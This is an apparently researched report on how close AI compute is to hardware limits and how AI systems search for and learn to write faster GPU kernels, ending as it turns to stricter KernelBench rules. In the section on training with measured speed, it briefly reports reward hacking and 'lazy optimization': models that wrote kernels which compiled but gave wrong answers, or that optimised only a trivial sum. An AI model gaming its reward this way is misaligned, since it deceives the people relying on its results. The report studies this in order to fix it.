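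The bigger reason is memory. Users served together can share each read of the parameters, but each user's conversation has a separate stored record that must also be read. In a 70-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's design, each token of conversation adds about 0.33 MB to this record. With 32 users and 10,000 tokens each, the records take up 105 GB on top of 140 GB of parameters. A Rubin GPU would need 12.8 ms to read all of this and about 1.3 ms to do the arithmetic, so even perfect code would reach only 10% utilisation. A better kernel therefore could not recover most of the idle arithmetic capacity in serving.

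### Gains from software on the same chip

Another way to estimate the waste is to measure how much faster an unchanged chip becomes as its software improves. Companies repeatedly submit results on standard tasks to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA reported in March 2024 that the H100 had become nearly three times as fast on GPT-J, a small language model, in six months. In the next round, that August, it reported gains of up to 27% on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

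The two rounds cover different chips and models, but one would expect a large early gain followed by smaller ones when engineers start with the easiest problems. MLPerf allows lower precision if the answers stay accurate enough, so these gains do not always come from removing waste.

### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

The FlashAttention kernels show what happens to well-tuned code when the hardware changes. Tri Dao and colleagues published the first version in 2022.

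| Version | Main change | Chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | keeps the table of scores on the chip | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | also splits the work along the length of the text, so that more of the chip stays busy | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | has some threads load data while others calculate, and supports 8-bit numbers | H100 | up to 75% |
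| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | overlaps more of the work and speeds up the exponentials | B200 | up to 71% |

FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of peak performance on the H100, half its best share on the A100. FlashAttention-3 was up to twice as fast on the H100, according to Modular, and brought utilisation back to the level FlashAttention-2 had reached on the A100.

The B200 created a different problem. Attention uses the exponential function to turn each score into a weight, and a separate unit on the chip calculates exponentials. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, compare the speeds of the two units. In each clock cycle, one of the B200's processor clusters can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. For a block of 128 by 128 scores, with 128 numbers describing each token:

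time for the matrix work = 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

time for the exponentials = 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles

On the H100, the matrix work took 2,048 cycles and the exponentials took 1,024. For the next chip, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the Tensor Cores, which do the matrix work, but not of the unit that computes exponentials. Both jobs therefore took 1,024 cycles, and a kernel that did them in turn would leave the Tensor Cores idle half the time.

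FlashAttention-4 alternates between two blocks, so the Tensor Cores work on one while the exponential unit works on the other. It also calculates some of the exponentials with a polynomial, on general-purpose arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. When an attention kernel encounters a larger score, it normally corrects its earlier results. FlashAttention-4 skips the small corrections and adjusts the total at the end, which leaves the answer the same.

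Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. The bottleneck in this pass is reading from on-chip memory. FlashAttention-4 reduces these reads by pairing processor clusters so that each cluster loads half of a shared input.

FlashAttention-4 ran the forward pass 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. According to the team's blog post of the same name, NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast. Developers who use the library therefore got most of this gain by updating it.

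Even FlashAttention-4 had some speed left to gain. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel with 7.3% higher throughput on the B200, averaged over 24 cases. It was 13% faster in the forward pass when every token can attend to every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Part of the gain comes from computing the exponential less precisely, so the two kernels don't do quite the same calculation.

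Utilisation has peaked at 71–75% on three generations of chips, and much of the work since 2023 has gone into returning to that level. At 71%, a future version could run at most 1.4x as fast without changing the calculation or its precision. This supports the sceptics' point that gains from tuning do not compound from one chip to the next.

### How far kernels are from the hardware bound

Unusually good engineers have worked on attention code. To find out how much faster other code could run, NVIDIA researchers calculate the hardware bound for many programs and compare it with the measured running times. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates the calculation. A language model first rewrites the program as simple loops, and the tool checks that the rewritten version gives the same outputs as the original. Conventional software then counts the operations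 and the bytes moved.

They applied it to KernelBench, a collection of AI programs written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Researchers use the collection to test AI systems that write kernels. The table gives the average running time on an H100 as a multiple of the bound, with and without PyTorch's automatic compiler.

| Type of program | Standard PyTorch | With the compiler |
|---|---|---|
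| Single operations | 4.3x | 3.7x |
| Short sequences of operations | 21.6x | 14.3x |
| Parts of models | 54.6x | 47.7x |
| Full models | 10.2x | 4.8x |

Sequences have more room than single operations because the bound assumes fused kernels, whereas standard PyTorch usually runs each step separately.

These figures overstate how much speed an engineer could gain, because the bound assumes that the chip's fast memory can hold everything the program will reuse. When Huang and colleagues accounted for the memory's actual size, the estimated maximum speedup fell from 4.3x to 1.9x for single operations and from 21.6x to 10.5x for short sequences.

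Small jobs also appear to have more room for speedup than they do. One example in the paper, a pair of small matrix multiplications, has a bound of 0.82 microseconds, but starting a kernel on a GPU usually takes a few microseconds. Rewriting the kernel's arithmetic would not remove that delay. Many KernelBench programs also come from older models that few companies still run at scale.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a more realistic test from 235 pieces of 124 recent models, which they ran on the B200. They score each kernel by how much of the time above the hardware bound it removes:

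score = 1 / (1 + (T − B) / (T₀ − B))

T is the kernel's running time, T₀ is the baseline's running time, and B is the bound. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Kernels written by AI agents had a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch originals, so the median kernel removed about 63% of the time above the bound. Huang and colleagues report that the best running times on this benchmark were still 10 to 36 times the bound on average, depending on the category. Many of the test cases are small, so part of that gap is start-up delay.

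The comparison also shows why a kernel's speedup is a poor guide to how much faster it could still get. Across the benchmark, speedup over PyTorch barely correlated with distance from the bound (r = 0.10). Some kernels ran ten times as fast as the original but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

Knowing the bound also saves effort. Hari and colleagues had AI agents stop working on a kernel once it was close to the bound or had stopped improving. This cut the agents' token use by 19–43% while keeping at least 95% of the average speedup.

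The remaining gains are smaller for code that specialists have already tuned. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1.23x speedup over hand-tuned kernels for training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In a separate test, the paper's system found a version of a kernel that ran at the same speed but used 11.6% less energy.

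### Cheaper calculations with nearly the same result

Developers can go beyond the hardware bound of a computation by changing the computation, most commonly by lowering its precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. *MpFA* (2026) explains that such factors keep rounding errors local, but a kernel has to carry them along with the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, moving from 16 bits to this format cuts the parameters from 140 GB to 39 GB and the minimum time per token for one user from 7.3 ms to about 2 ms, a gain of 3.6x. A developer already using 8 bits would gain about 1.8x.

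The loss in quality seems to be small at 4 bits. NVIDIA found that moving DeepSeek's R1 model from 8 bits to the 4-bit format NVFP4 lowered its accuracy by 1% or less on most tests. But NVIDIA has an interest in this result because it sells the chips that support the format, and the loss can be larger on difficult tasks even when the average is small.

Lower precision helps less when something other than matrix arithmetic or parameter reads limits speed. The B200's Tensor Cores are four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that 4-bit attention gains much less because the unit that computes exponentials is no faster. Converting the attention weights to 4 bits also adds work at the slowest point in the kernel. On this chip, using 4 bits was worthwhile only for the first of attention's two matrix multiplications.

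Going below 4 bits gives even less of the expected gain. A parameter that can only be −1, 0 or 1 needs about 1.58 bits, a tenth of the usual 16. Yet in *RSR-core* (2026), models with such parameters generated text only 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast on a GPU as in a standard 16-bit program. On an ordinary processor, the speedup reached 62x over a standard program that produced only 0.2 tokens a second, but was 2.1x over a better program. *APT-LLM* (2025) attributes such shortfalls partly to chips' lack of circuits for unusual formats, which means the program has to convert the numbers before using them. Models also usually need special training to work at this precision.

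Sparsity means skipping part of the calculation. Skipping zeros can double the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's chips, but setting enough parameters to zero usually lowers a finished model's quality unless the developer trains it further. Mixture-of-experts models save much more. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, an eighteenth of the total. The gain is less than 18x because an ordinary model could reach the same quality with far fewer than 671 billion parameters. Different users' tokens also need different parameters, so each fetch from memory serves fewer users.

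Caching, which means storing results for reuse, does not reduce the quality of a model's output. All serious systems already cache the record of the conversation, because otherwise the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. A newer technique keeps the record of text that many requests begin with, such as a long set of instructions. DeepSeek said that 56% of the input tokens it received were already cached this way, so it had to process only the other 44%, a gain of about 2.3x on that part of the work.

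Speculative decoding makes use of the arithmetic units that sit idle while a model generates text. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, fetching its parameters only once. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If the small model proposes k tokens and each has a chance a of acceptance, then:

average tokens per check = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

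If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per check instead of one. The time spent running the small model reduces the gain. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias measured speedups of 2x to 3x in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). Their rule for accepting guesses leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged, so quality does not suffer.

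The gain shrinks as an operator batches more users' requests together, because batching uses the same idle arithmetic units. Multiplying the speedups from all these methods would therefore overstate the total gain.

### Fewer operations

A program can sometimes reach exactly the same result with less arithmetic by changing the order of its steps. To multiply two n-by-n matrices and a column of n numbers, a program can multiply the two matrices first, which takes about n³ multiplications, or multiply the second matrix by the column first, which takes about 2n² in total. Huang and colleagues found that for a chain of multiplications in DeepSeek's attention design, working from left to right takes 2.04 times as many operations as the best order.

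The standard method for multiplying two n×n matrices needs about 2n³ operations, counting additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose operation count grows only as n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

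As with the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, the gain at any given size depends on a constant factor. If the new method needs C × n^2.25 operations, it beats the standard one only when n is larger than (C/2)^(4/3):

| Constant C | Rows at which the new method starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| 1 million | about 40 million |
| 1 billion | about 400 billion |

Matrices in AI models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. A matrix with 40 million rows and 40 million columns would take up 3.2 petabytes at two bytes per number.

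Nobody has published a constant for a practical version. OpenAI's original argument for the upper limit showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Its basic step obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications. By Pass's formula, setting c to 10 can lower the exponent to about 2.37, close to the earlier record, and setting it to 100 can lower it to about 2.26. But the basic step saves only about 2% of the multiplications when c is 100, compared with 17% when c is 10, and the algorithm needs many layers of these steps before the saving outweighs its overhead.

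Methods with higher exponents are closer to practical use. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 64, but requires 204 other operations. Engineers can apply it to larger matrices by splitting each one into 16 blocks and treating the blocks as entries. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, it needs about 7.4 × n^2.79 operations, which is fewer than the standard method needs once n passes roughly 540. At n = 8,192, the standard method would need about 1.8 times as many operations.

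Counting operations leaves out the time spent moving data. Suppose a Rubin GPU applied the method once to matrices with 8,192 rows. The standard multiplication takes 0.27 ms, and skipping a quarter of the block multiplications would save about 0.07 ms. If each of the 204 other operations read its blocks from main memory and wrote the result back, they would move about 5 GB, which would take another 0.27 ms. The method can save time overall only if a kernel combines most of these steps on the chip. The additions and subtractions can also enlarge rounding errors, which is a particular problem at low precision. The paper leaves practical speed tests to future work.

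Researchers are still working on practical versions of fast matrix multiplication. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on using it at low precision, cites another 2026 paper whose title refers to surpassing "hardware peaks" with such methods. These methods can appear to exceed 100% utilisation because engineers usually calculate utilisation from the standard number of operations, and these methods need fewer.

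Data movement also limits what any future method could achieve. OpenAI's paper gives a minimum number of multiplications for each matrix size, though the Lean version does not cover its exact constant. For matrices with 8,192 rows, that minimum is about 1/1,700 of the standard number. But the Rubin GPU still needs 0.02 ms to read the inputs and write the result, so this multiplication would be only about 13 times as fast even if the arithmetic took no time. Maier does not expect the new exponent to change practical computing.

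### Estimates of the room left

The gains below overlap, and many developers already use some of the methods, so the total gain for any one system is much smaller than all the gains multiplied together.

| Kind of gain | Example | Room left | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation, less waste | training a large model | less than 2.3–2.6x | communication between chips, power |
| | the best attention kernels | less than 1.4x | exponentials, on-chip memory |
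| | full models in compiled PyTorch | less than 4.8x | size of fast memory, start-up delays |
| Cheaper computation | 4-bit parameters | up to 3.6x from 16 bits, 1.8x from 8 bits | loss of accuracy |
| | speculative decoding | 2–3x with few users | idle arithmetic, which runs out as users are added |
| | reusing stored input | about 2.3x on input at DeepSeek, already in use | how often requests repeat text |
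| Fewer operations | better order of multiplications | about 2x in one attention design | applies only to some chains of steps |
| | the 48-multiplication method | at most 1.33x per round | extra data movement, rounding errors |
| | methods near the 9/4 exponent | none yet at practical sizes | enormous constant factors |

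## How AI systems make code faster

To gain the remaining speed, an AI system has to find faster versions of a program that people and compilers have missed. Automatic methods have searched for them since the 1980s by generating new versions and testing each one. Newer methods can try a wider range of changes.

### Autotuning, superoptimisers and learned compilers

ATLAS, a library of matrix routines that Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra introduced in 1998, tuned itself to each computer. During installation it generated many versions of its matrix multiplication code with different tile sizes and loop structures, timed them, and kept the fastest. FFTW, which Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson released in 1997, does something similar for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into frequencies. A program can break a large transform into smaller ones in many ways, and FFTW times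 the alternatives to find a good one for the machine.

Chip companies still use this method, called autotuning. AMD's *Iteratively Tuning hipBLASLt TensileLite Kernels* describes tuning runs for matrix multiplication that list a median of 1,126 combinations of settings. Each round includes the current best version and replaces it only if another is strictly faster. Autotuning can only adjust settings that a programmer has provided.

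Superoptimisers do not have this restriction. Henry Massalin's original 1987 program tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that computed the required function. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so with 40 instructions to choose from, there are about 100 million sequences of five instructions and 10¹⁶ sequences of ten. A later superoptimiser, STOKE, makes random changes to existing machine code instead of trying every sequence. However, it handles only code without loops, according to *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026).

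Learned compilers reduce the time spent testing code by predicting how fast it will run. Halide, a language for image processing, lets programmers specify a calculation separately from its schedule, which sets the order of the work and how the cores share it. Hari and colleagues recount that this separation made it possible to search for good schedules systematically. In 2018 TVM, a compiler for AI models, added a learned model that predicts running time from features of the code. TVM times only the most promising schedules on the chip and uses the results to improve its predictions. Halide's developers added a similar model in 2019. Such compilers can evaluate far more versions of a program than they could time, but they can only build versions from changes their designers programmed.

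### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to search for new algorithms. AlphaTensor (2022) treated matrix multiplication as a game. The starting position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler table that stands for one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned from its own games which moves to try.

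AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so AI models cannot use it. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer cut AlphaTensor's count for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 96 to 95. Google DeepMind also trained AlphaTensor to find methods that ran fast on particular chips, and reported that these were 10–20% faster than the usual ones for large matrices. There is no public sign that the main GPU libraries have adopted these methods.

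AlphaDev (2023) had more practical effect. It built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for correct output and speed. Its programs needed 17 instructions instead of 18 to sort three numbers, and 42 instead of 46 to sort five. The new routines became part of LLVM's widely used C++ library. Google DeepMind reported that they were up to 70% faster on lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, where other steps take most of the time.

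Both systems needed a specially designed game and separate training for each kind of problem. AlphaDev's sorting programs were only a few dozen instructions long, whereas a GPU kernel can be hundreds of lines long.

### Writing, testing and timing with a language model

A language model does not need a special game, because it has already learned ordinary programming languages from published code. It can suggest almost any change, from a new tile size to a different algorithm. Many of its suggestions are wrong or slow, so the system around it tests each one:

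1. The model reads a reference program and writes a new version.
2. A compiler translates the new version. If this fails, the error message goes back to the model.
3. The system runs both versions on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. Costa and colleagues also choose inputs that are likely to expose rounding errors and numbers too large for the format.
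4. If the outputs agree, the system times the new version. It runs the program a few times to warm up the chip, then takes repeated measurements with nothing else running.
5. A profiler measures what the chip was doing, such as how long it waited for memory.
6. The model receives the code, the timing and the profiler's readings, and tries again until the budget runs out.

Testing code can take an AI system longer than writing it. In one run of 40 attempts that Hari and colleagues timed, the language model took 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling the code took the other 79%. By Amdahl's law, even an instant model would have made that run only 1.27 times as fast. Reducing the number of attempts saves much more time.

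Feedback makes a large difference to kernel speed. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write each kernel in a single attempt and another to work through the whole loop. On average, kernels from the single-attempt model ran at 0.69 times the speed of PyTorch's compiled code, while kernels from the model that used the loop ran at 2.11 times.

### Searching among many versions

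A model that keeps revising one program can get stuck on a poor approach. Evolutionary search, the method behind AlphaEvolve, avoids this by keeping a population of programs:

```
population = [original program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = pick programs from the population,
              mostly fast ones, but some that work differently
    child   = language model rewrites a parent, after reading
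              the parents' code, times and error messages
    if child does not compile or gives wrong outputs:
        score = 0
    else:
        score = original running time / child's running time
    add child and its score to the population
    drop weak programs, but never the fastest correct one
return the fastest correct program
```

Selection and scoring work as in older evolutionary methods. The main difference is that a language model makes the mutations. A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model can make a large change that still compiles, such as replacing one way of adding up numbers with another.

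KernelPro, the system that Gai and colleagues built, arranges its attempts as a tree instead, with each new kernel branching off the one it revises. To decide which branch to follow, it calculates a score for each kernel:

selection score = average reward + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has visited this kernel and N is the number of times it has visited the kernel's parent. The reward for a correct kernel is the natural logarithm of its speedup. A kernel with wrong output gets −2, and one that crashes or does not compile gets −3. The logarithm keeps a 100x speedup on an easy problem from dominating the search.

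Suppose the search has visited one kernel 20 times with an average reward of 0.69 (a 2x speedup), and its sibling twice with an average of 0.18 (1.2x). If their parent has 22 visits, the first kernel scores 1.25 and the second 1.94, so the search returns to the second, which is slower but less explored.

On 42 KernelBench tasks, tree search gave an average speedup of 4.60x, compared with 3.65x for a greedy search that always built on the best kernel so far. The greedy search did better on eight tasks, probably because those tasks had one obvious route to a fast program. In one difficult case, tree search failed 43 times before it found a working kernel. That kernel ran at 0.75 times PyTorch's speed, and two revisions raised this to 2.79 times.

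### The Stanford kernels of May 2025

Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, used a simple search to generate kernels. They wanted training data for a kernel-writing model, but some of the kernels were already faster than PyTorch's own. In each round, OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described optimisation ideas in plain language, taking earlier ideas into account. The model then wrote several kernels for each idea, and the fastest became starting points for the next round.

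The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published every round of one search for faster convolution code. A convolution slides small grids of weights across an image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. PyTorch took 1.41 ms to run the convolution on an NVIDIA L40S.

| Round | Main change | Time (ms) | Share of PyTorch's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a plain GPU kernel | 7.02 | 20% |
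| 1 | Read unchanging data through a special cache | 7.54 | 19% |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication for the Tensor Cores | 3.46 | 41% |
| 3 | Load the next data during the calculation | 3.67 | 39% |
| 4 | Start again from an earlier matrix multiplication kernel | 3.46 | 41% |
| 5 | Work out data positions once and reuse them | 1.91 | 75% |
| 6 | Do the same for another set of positions | 1.37 | 104% |
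| 7 | Give each group of threads its own output buffer | 1.38 | 103% |
| 8 | Store the starting coordinates of the input | 1.37 | 104% |
| 9 | Load the next tile from on-chip memory during the calculation | 1.36 | 105% |
| 10 | Reuse stored positions when writing the results | 1.07 | 134% |
| 11 | Simplify the 16-bit arithmetic | 1.21 | 117% |
| 12 | Overlap loads from main memory with the calculation | 1.01 | 141% |
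| 13 | Write to on-chip memory in larger pieces | 0.795 | 180% |

The final kernel was almost nine times as fast as the first. Much of the gain came from rounds 5, 6 and 10, which removed repeated divisions that the kernel used to find its data. The order of the changes also mattered. Loading data during the calculation slowed the kernel in round 3 but sped it up in round 12, probably because the repeated divisions were no longer delaying it.

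The search was not fully automatic. The researchers wrote the idea for round 4 themselves and supplied a matrix multiplication kernel that their system had generated earlier, because they knew a fast convolution would need one.

| Operation | Speed compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 32-bit | 101% |
| Softmax, 32-bit | 112% |
| Convolution, 32-bit | 180% |
| Convolution and the two steps after it, 32-bit | 290% |
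| Layer normalisation, 32-bit | 484% |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 52% |
| Attention, 16-bit | 9% |

The results were strong for 32-bit programs but weak for the 16-bit ones that matter most for AI. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that engineers put less work into 32-bit code for recent chips because few AI systems still use it, which would make PyTorch easier to beat. The rules also allowed a kernel to calculate in 16 bits if its results stayed within the tolerance. The convolution kernel did this from round 2, so part of its gain came from lower precision. Each kernel also had to work for only one input size, whereas PyTorch's code has to handle many.

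Still, the search used only about 3 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens. Its first attention code ran at less than 1% of PyTorch's speed, and a few months earlier the same team could not get a language model to write a working version.

### Training a model on measured speed

Search leaves the language model unchanged, so its success depends on what the model can already write. Reinforcement learning on measured speed improves the model itself. The model writes several kernels for the same task and a test system scores them. Training then makes code like the better kernels more likely and code like the worse ones less likely. A common method calculates the size of the adjustment from:

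advantage = (kernel's score − average score for the task) / standard deviation of the scores

The reward is sparse because most early attempts earn nothing. If a model writes a working kernel 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 attempts in a batch fail and score zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. Models rarely write working kernels at first partly because they have seen little GPU code. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, makes up less than 0.01% of one standard collection of training code.

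Their model scored zero for a failed kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one. Many failed kernels needed only a small fix, but they earned no more than useless ones. Giving credit for code that merely compiled did not help, because the model then produced kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers. What worked was to let the model revise its kernels and to give each attempt some credit for the attempts that followed:

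credit = score + 0.4 × next score + 0.4² × the score after that + …

Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half PyTorch's speed, and the third runs at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The failed kernel receives 0.32 for leading to the second and 0.29 for leading to the third, or about 0.61 in total. The best kernels from a model trained this way averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 0.85 times for a model trained on single attempts. Another remedy for sparse rewards is to start with easier problems. *DICE* (2026) describes training on single operations before whole models.

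The reward is noisy as well. A kernel's measured time changes if the chip's clock speed varies or another program is using the chip, and a single false reading of 50x would dominate its batch. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs only one task on each GPU at a time and counts no speedup above 3x. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the median of five runs and scores speedups on a logarithmic scale, where 2x earns 1 point and 16x earns the maximum of 4.

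Even accurate timings can mislead, because a 3x speedup may be easy on one task and impossible on another. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the speedup with four fixed rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than standard PyTorch | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both standard and compiled PyTorch | 3 |

With these rewards, the model's kernels averaged 2.11 times the speed of compiled PyTorch, compared with 1.25 times when the reward was the speedup itself, even though the speedup carries more information.

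The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. The model gave some necessary pieces of CUDA code a probability of about one in a billion. At such low values, small rounding differences between the software that generated the code and the software that trained the model made the updates swing wildly. Training the model first on single attempts and then on its own successful runs kept the main training stable for 150 steps.

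Apart from reward hacking, models can learn to settle for small gains, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the rest of the program to PyTorch. During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. In response, the team used the profiler to reward kernels that dealt with the slowest parts of the program.

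### Advice, restricted languages and borrowed skills

Several 2026 systems try to get more from each attempt without retraining the model. One of them, KernelPro, turns profiler readings into advice. A raw reading might show that only 6% of the possible threads are active. KernelPro's report would add that each block of threads uses too much on-chip memory, suggest another way to combine the results, and estimate the speedup. KernelPro has 15 small analysis programs and uses the roofline model to choose which to run. It skips the Tensor Core check, for instance, if a kernel is memory-bound.

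| What the model received | Tasks solved, out of 42 | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No profiler readings | 32 | 3.35x |
| About 50 raw readings | 36 | 1.77x |
| Readings translated into advice | 42 | 4.00x |

The raw readings helped the model solve more tasks but nearly halved the average speedup. Gai and colleagues think the readings led the model to improve measurements that had little effect on running time. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might interpret the readings better by itself.

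The advice also helped on the mixture-of-experts training kernel, which KernelPro improved from 0.07 to 1.23 times the speed of expert code. Better memory access brought it to 0.97 times by iteration 14, and smaller tiles that let more threads run at once contributed to the final gain at iteration 18. KernelPro also detected 37 versions of the kernel that ran without using the Tensor Cores, a problem the model might not have noticed from the timings.

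Hari and colleagues simplified the code by designing a small language in which a kernel often takes only 10 to 20 lines. The model chooses the tile size, the number format and which operations to fuse, and a conventional compiler rejects impossible combinations and writes the detailed code. They also gave the model an estimate of the hardware bound, so that it could try bolder changes when a kernel was far from that bound. The table shows average speedups over PyTorch on 59 KernelBench tasks.

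| Model | Ordinary GPU code | Restricted language | Restricted language and hardware bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40x | 1.27x | 1.56x |
| GPT-5 | 0.86x | 1.69x | 2.07x |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04x | 2.85x | no further gain |

Both aids helped the weakest model most. With them, GPT-5-mini beat an unaided GPT-5, which cost five times as much per token. The benefit may be even smaller for the models of late 2026. A model writing in a restricted language also can't use any optimisation that the language's designers left out.

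Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *KLineage* that models can already name most optimisations but cannot identify when each one applies. Their system takes an expert-written kernel and removes one optimisation at a time, checking that the simpler version still works. It then reverses each step and records the conditions that made the optimisation possible. Five expert kernels yielded 52 such "skills" for the H100, for $131. On five new operations, an agent with these skills wrote kernels 1.73 times as fast as those of an agent that had only the experts' source code.

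### A language model in place of the compiler

Programmers often write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python, and Triton's compiler turns them into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. Costa and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra more freedom by having it write the PTX directly. The model then improves the code through the usual tests and timings. Like a superoptimiser, it can use any instruction, but it can also reorganise the whole calculation based on what the source program does.

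Its kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of autotuned code from Triton's compiler. Simple operations stayed within about 1% of Triton's speed because there was little left to gain. The 3.34x result came from a matrix multiplication with one-bit parameters, where the model passed the packed bits directly to the Tensor Cores, which Triton's compiler does not do. Five separate runs on an attention kernel gave speedups from 1.08x to 1.37x.

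This approach has only recently become competitive. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97%. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton. The researchers checked that the model was not just recalling familiar kernels. It correctly translated random programs that implemented no known algorithm, and when a program's name and comments contradicted its code, it followed the code.

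A language model is much slower and more expensive than a compiler. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while a language model's harder searches cost roughly $5 to $12 each. That can be worthwhile for a kernel that runs millions of times, but each result suits only one chip and one set of input sizes.

Correctness is a harder problem, because random tests can miss errors. Costa and colleagues tried accepting only kernels that an existing program could prove equivalent to the original. The 16-bit matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, because the proof program did not support many of the newest chip's instructions. After the team extended the program, it could verify the unrestricted versions of ten of the twelve common kernels and six of ten from recent research papers. The extension also increased the code that users must trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000,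 and a mistake in any of it could let a wrong kernel through.

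## What tests of AI-written code have found

In early 2025, language models rarely wrote GPU kernels that ran faster than PyTorch's own. By late 2026, the best model's kernels were faster on average than those written by specialists on a demanding test. Researchers over this period reported results ranging from slowdowns to speedups of several hundred times. Much of this variation arises because tests compare the new code with different baselines and check the code's output with different degrees of care.

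### KernelBench and the results of early 2025

KernelBench, released in February 2025, asks a model to replace PyTorch programs with faster GPU code. Its 250 problems consist of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 full models. After the usual checks and timings, the test system calculates:

fast_p = share of problems on which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch

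A correct kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch counts towards fast₁ but not fast₂. Every correct kernel counts towards fast₀, however slow it is.

*KernelBench* (2025) reports that models given one attempt per problem beat standard PyTorch on fewer than 20% of problems on average. Code from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, crashed less often than other models' code, but when it didn't crash, it gave wrong answers about as often.

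Single attempts understated what these models could do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, retested them the same month, letting them make many attempts at each problem and keeping the best one. This raised the average speedup from about 1.05x to 1.8x. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*KernelBench-Verified*, 2026) credit METR's study with showing how much the results depend on the computing power a tester is willing to use.

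METR had seen a similar effect in 2024, when *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared human experts with two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven research engineering tasks. One task was to speed up a kernel, and each model's best kernel was faster than those of all nine experts who tried it. Most of the models' attempts across the seven tasks scored close to zero, but the models submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, so they still produced a few very good ones.

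### How stricter rules changed the KernelBench scores

By 2026, models appeared to beat PyTorch comfortably on KernelBench. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on NVIDIA's H200 and changed two of the benchmark's rules.

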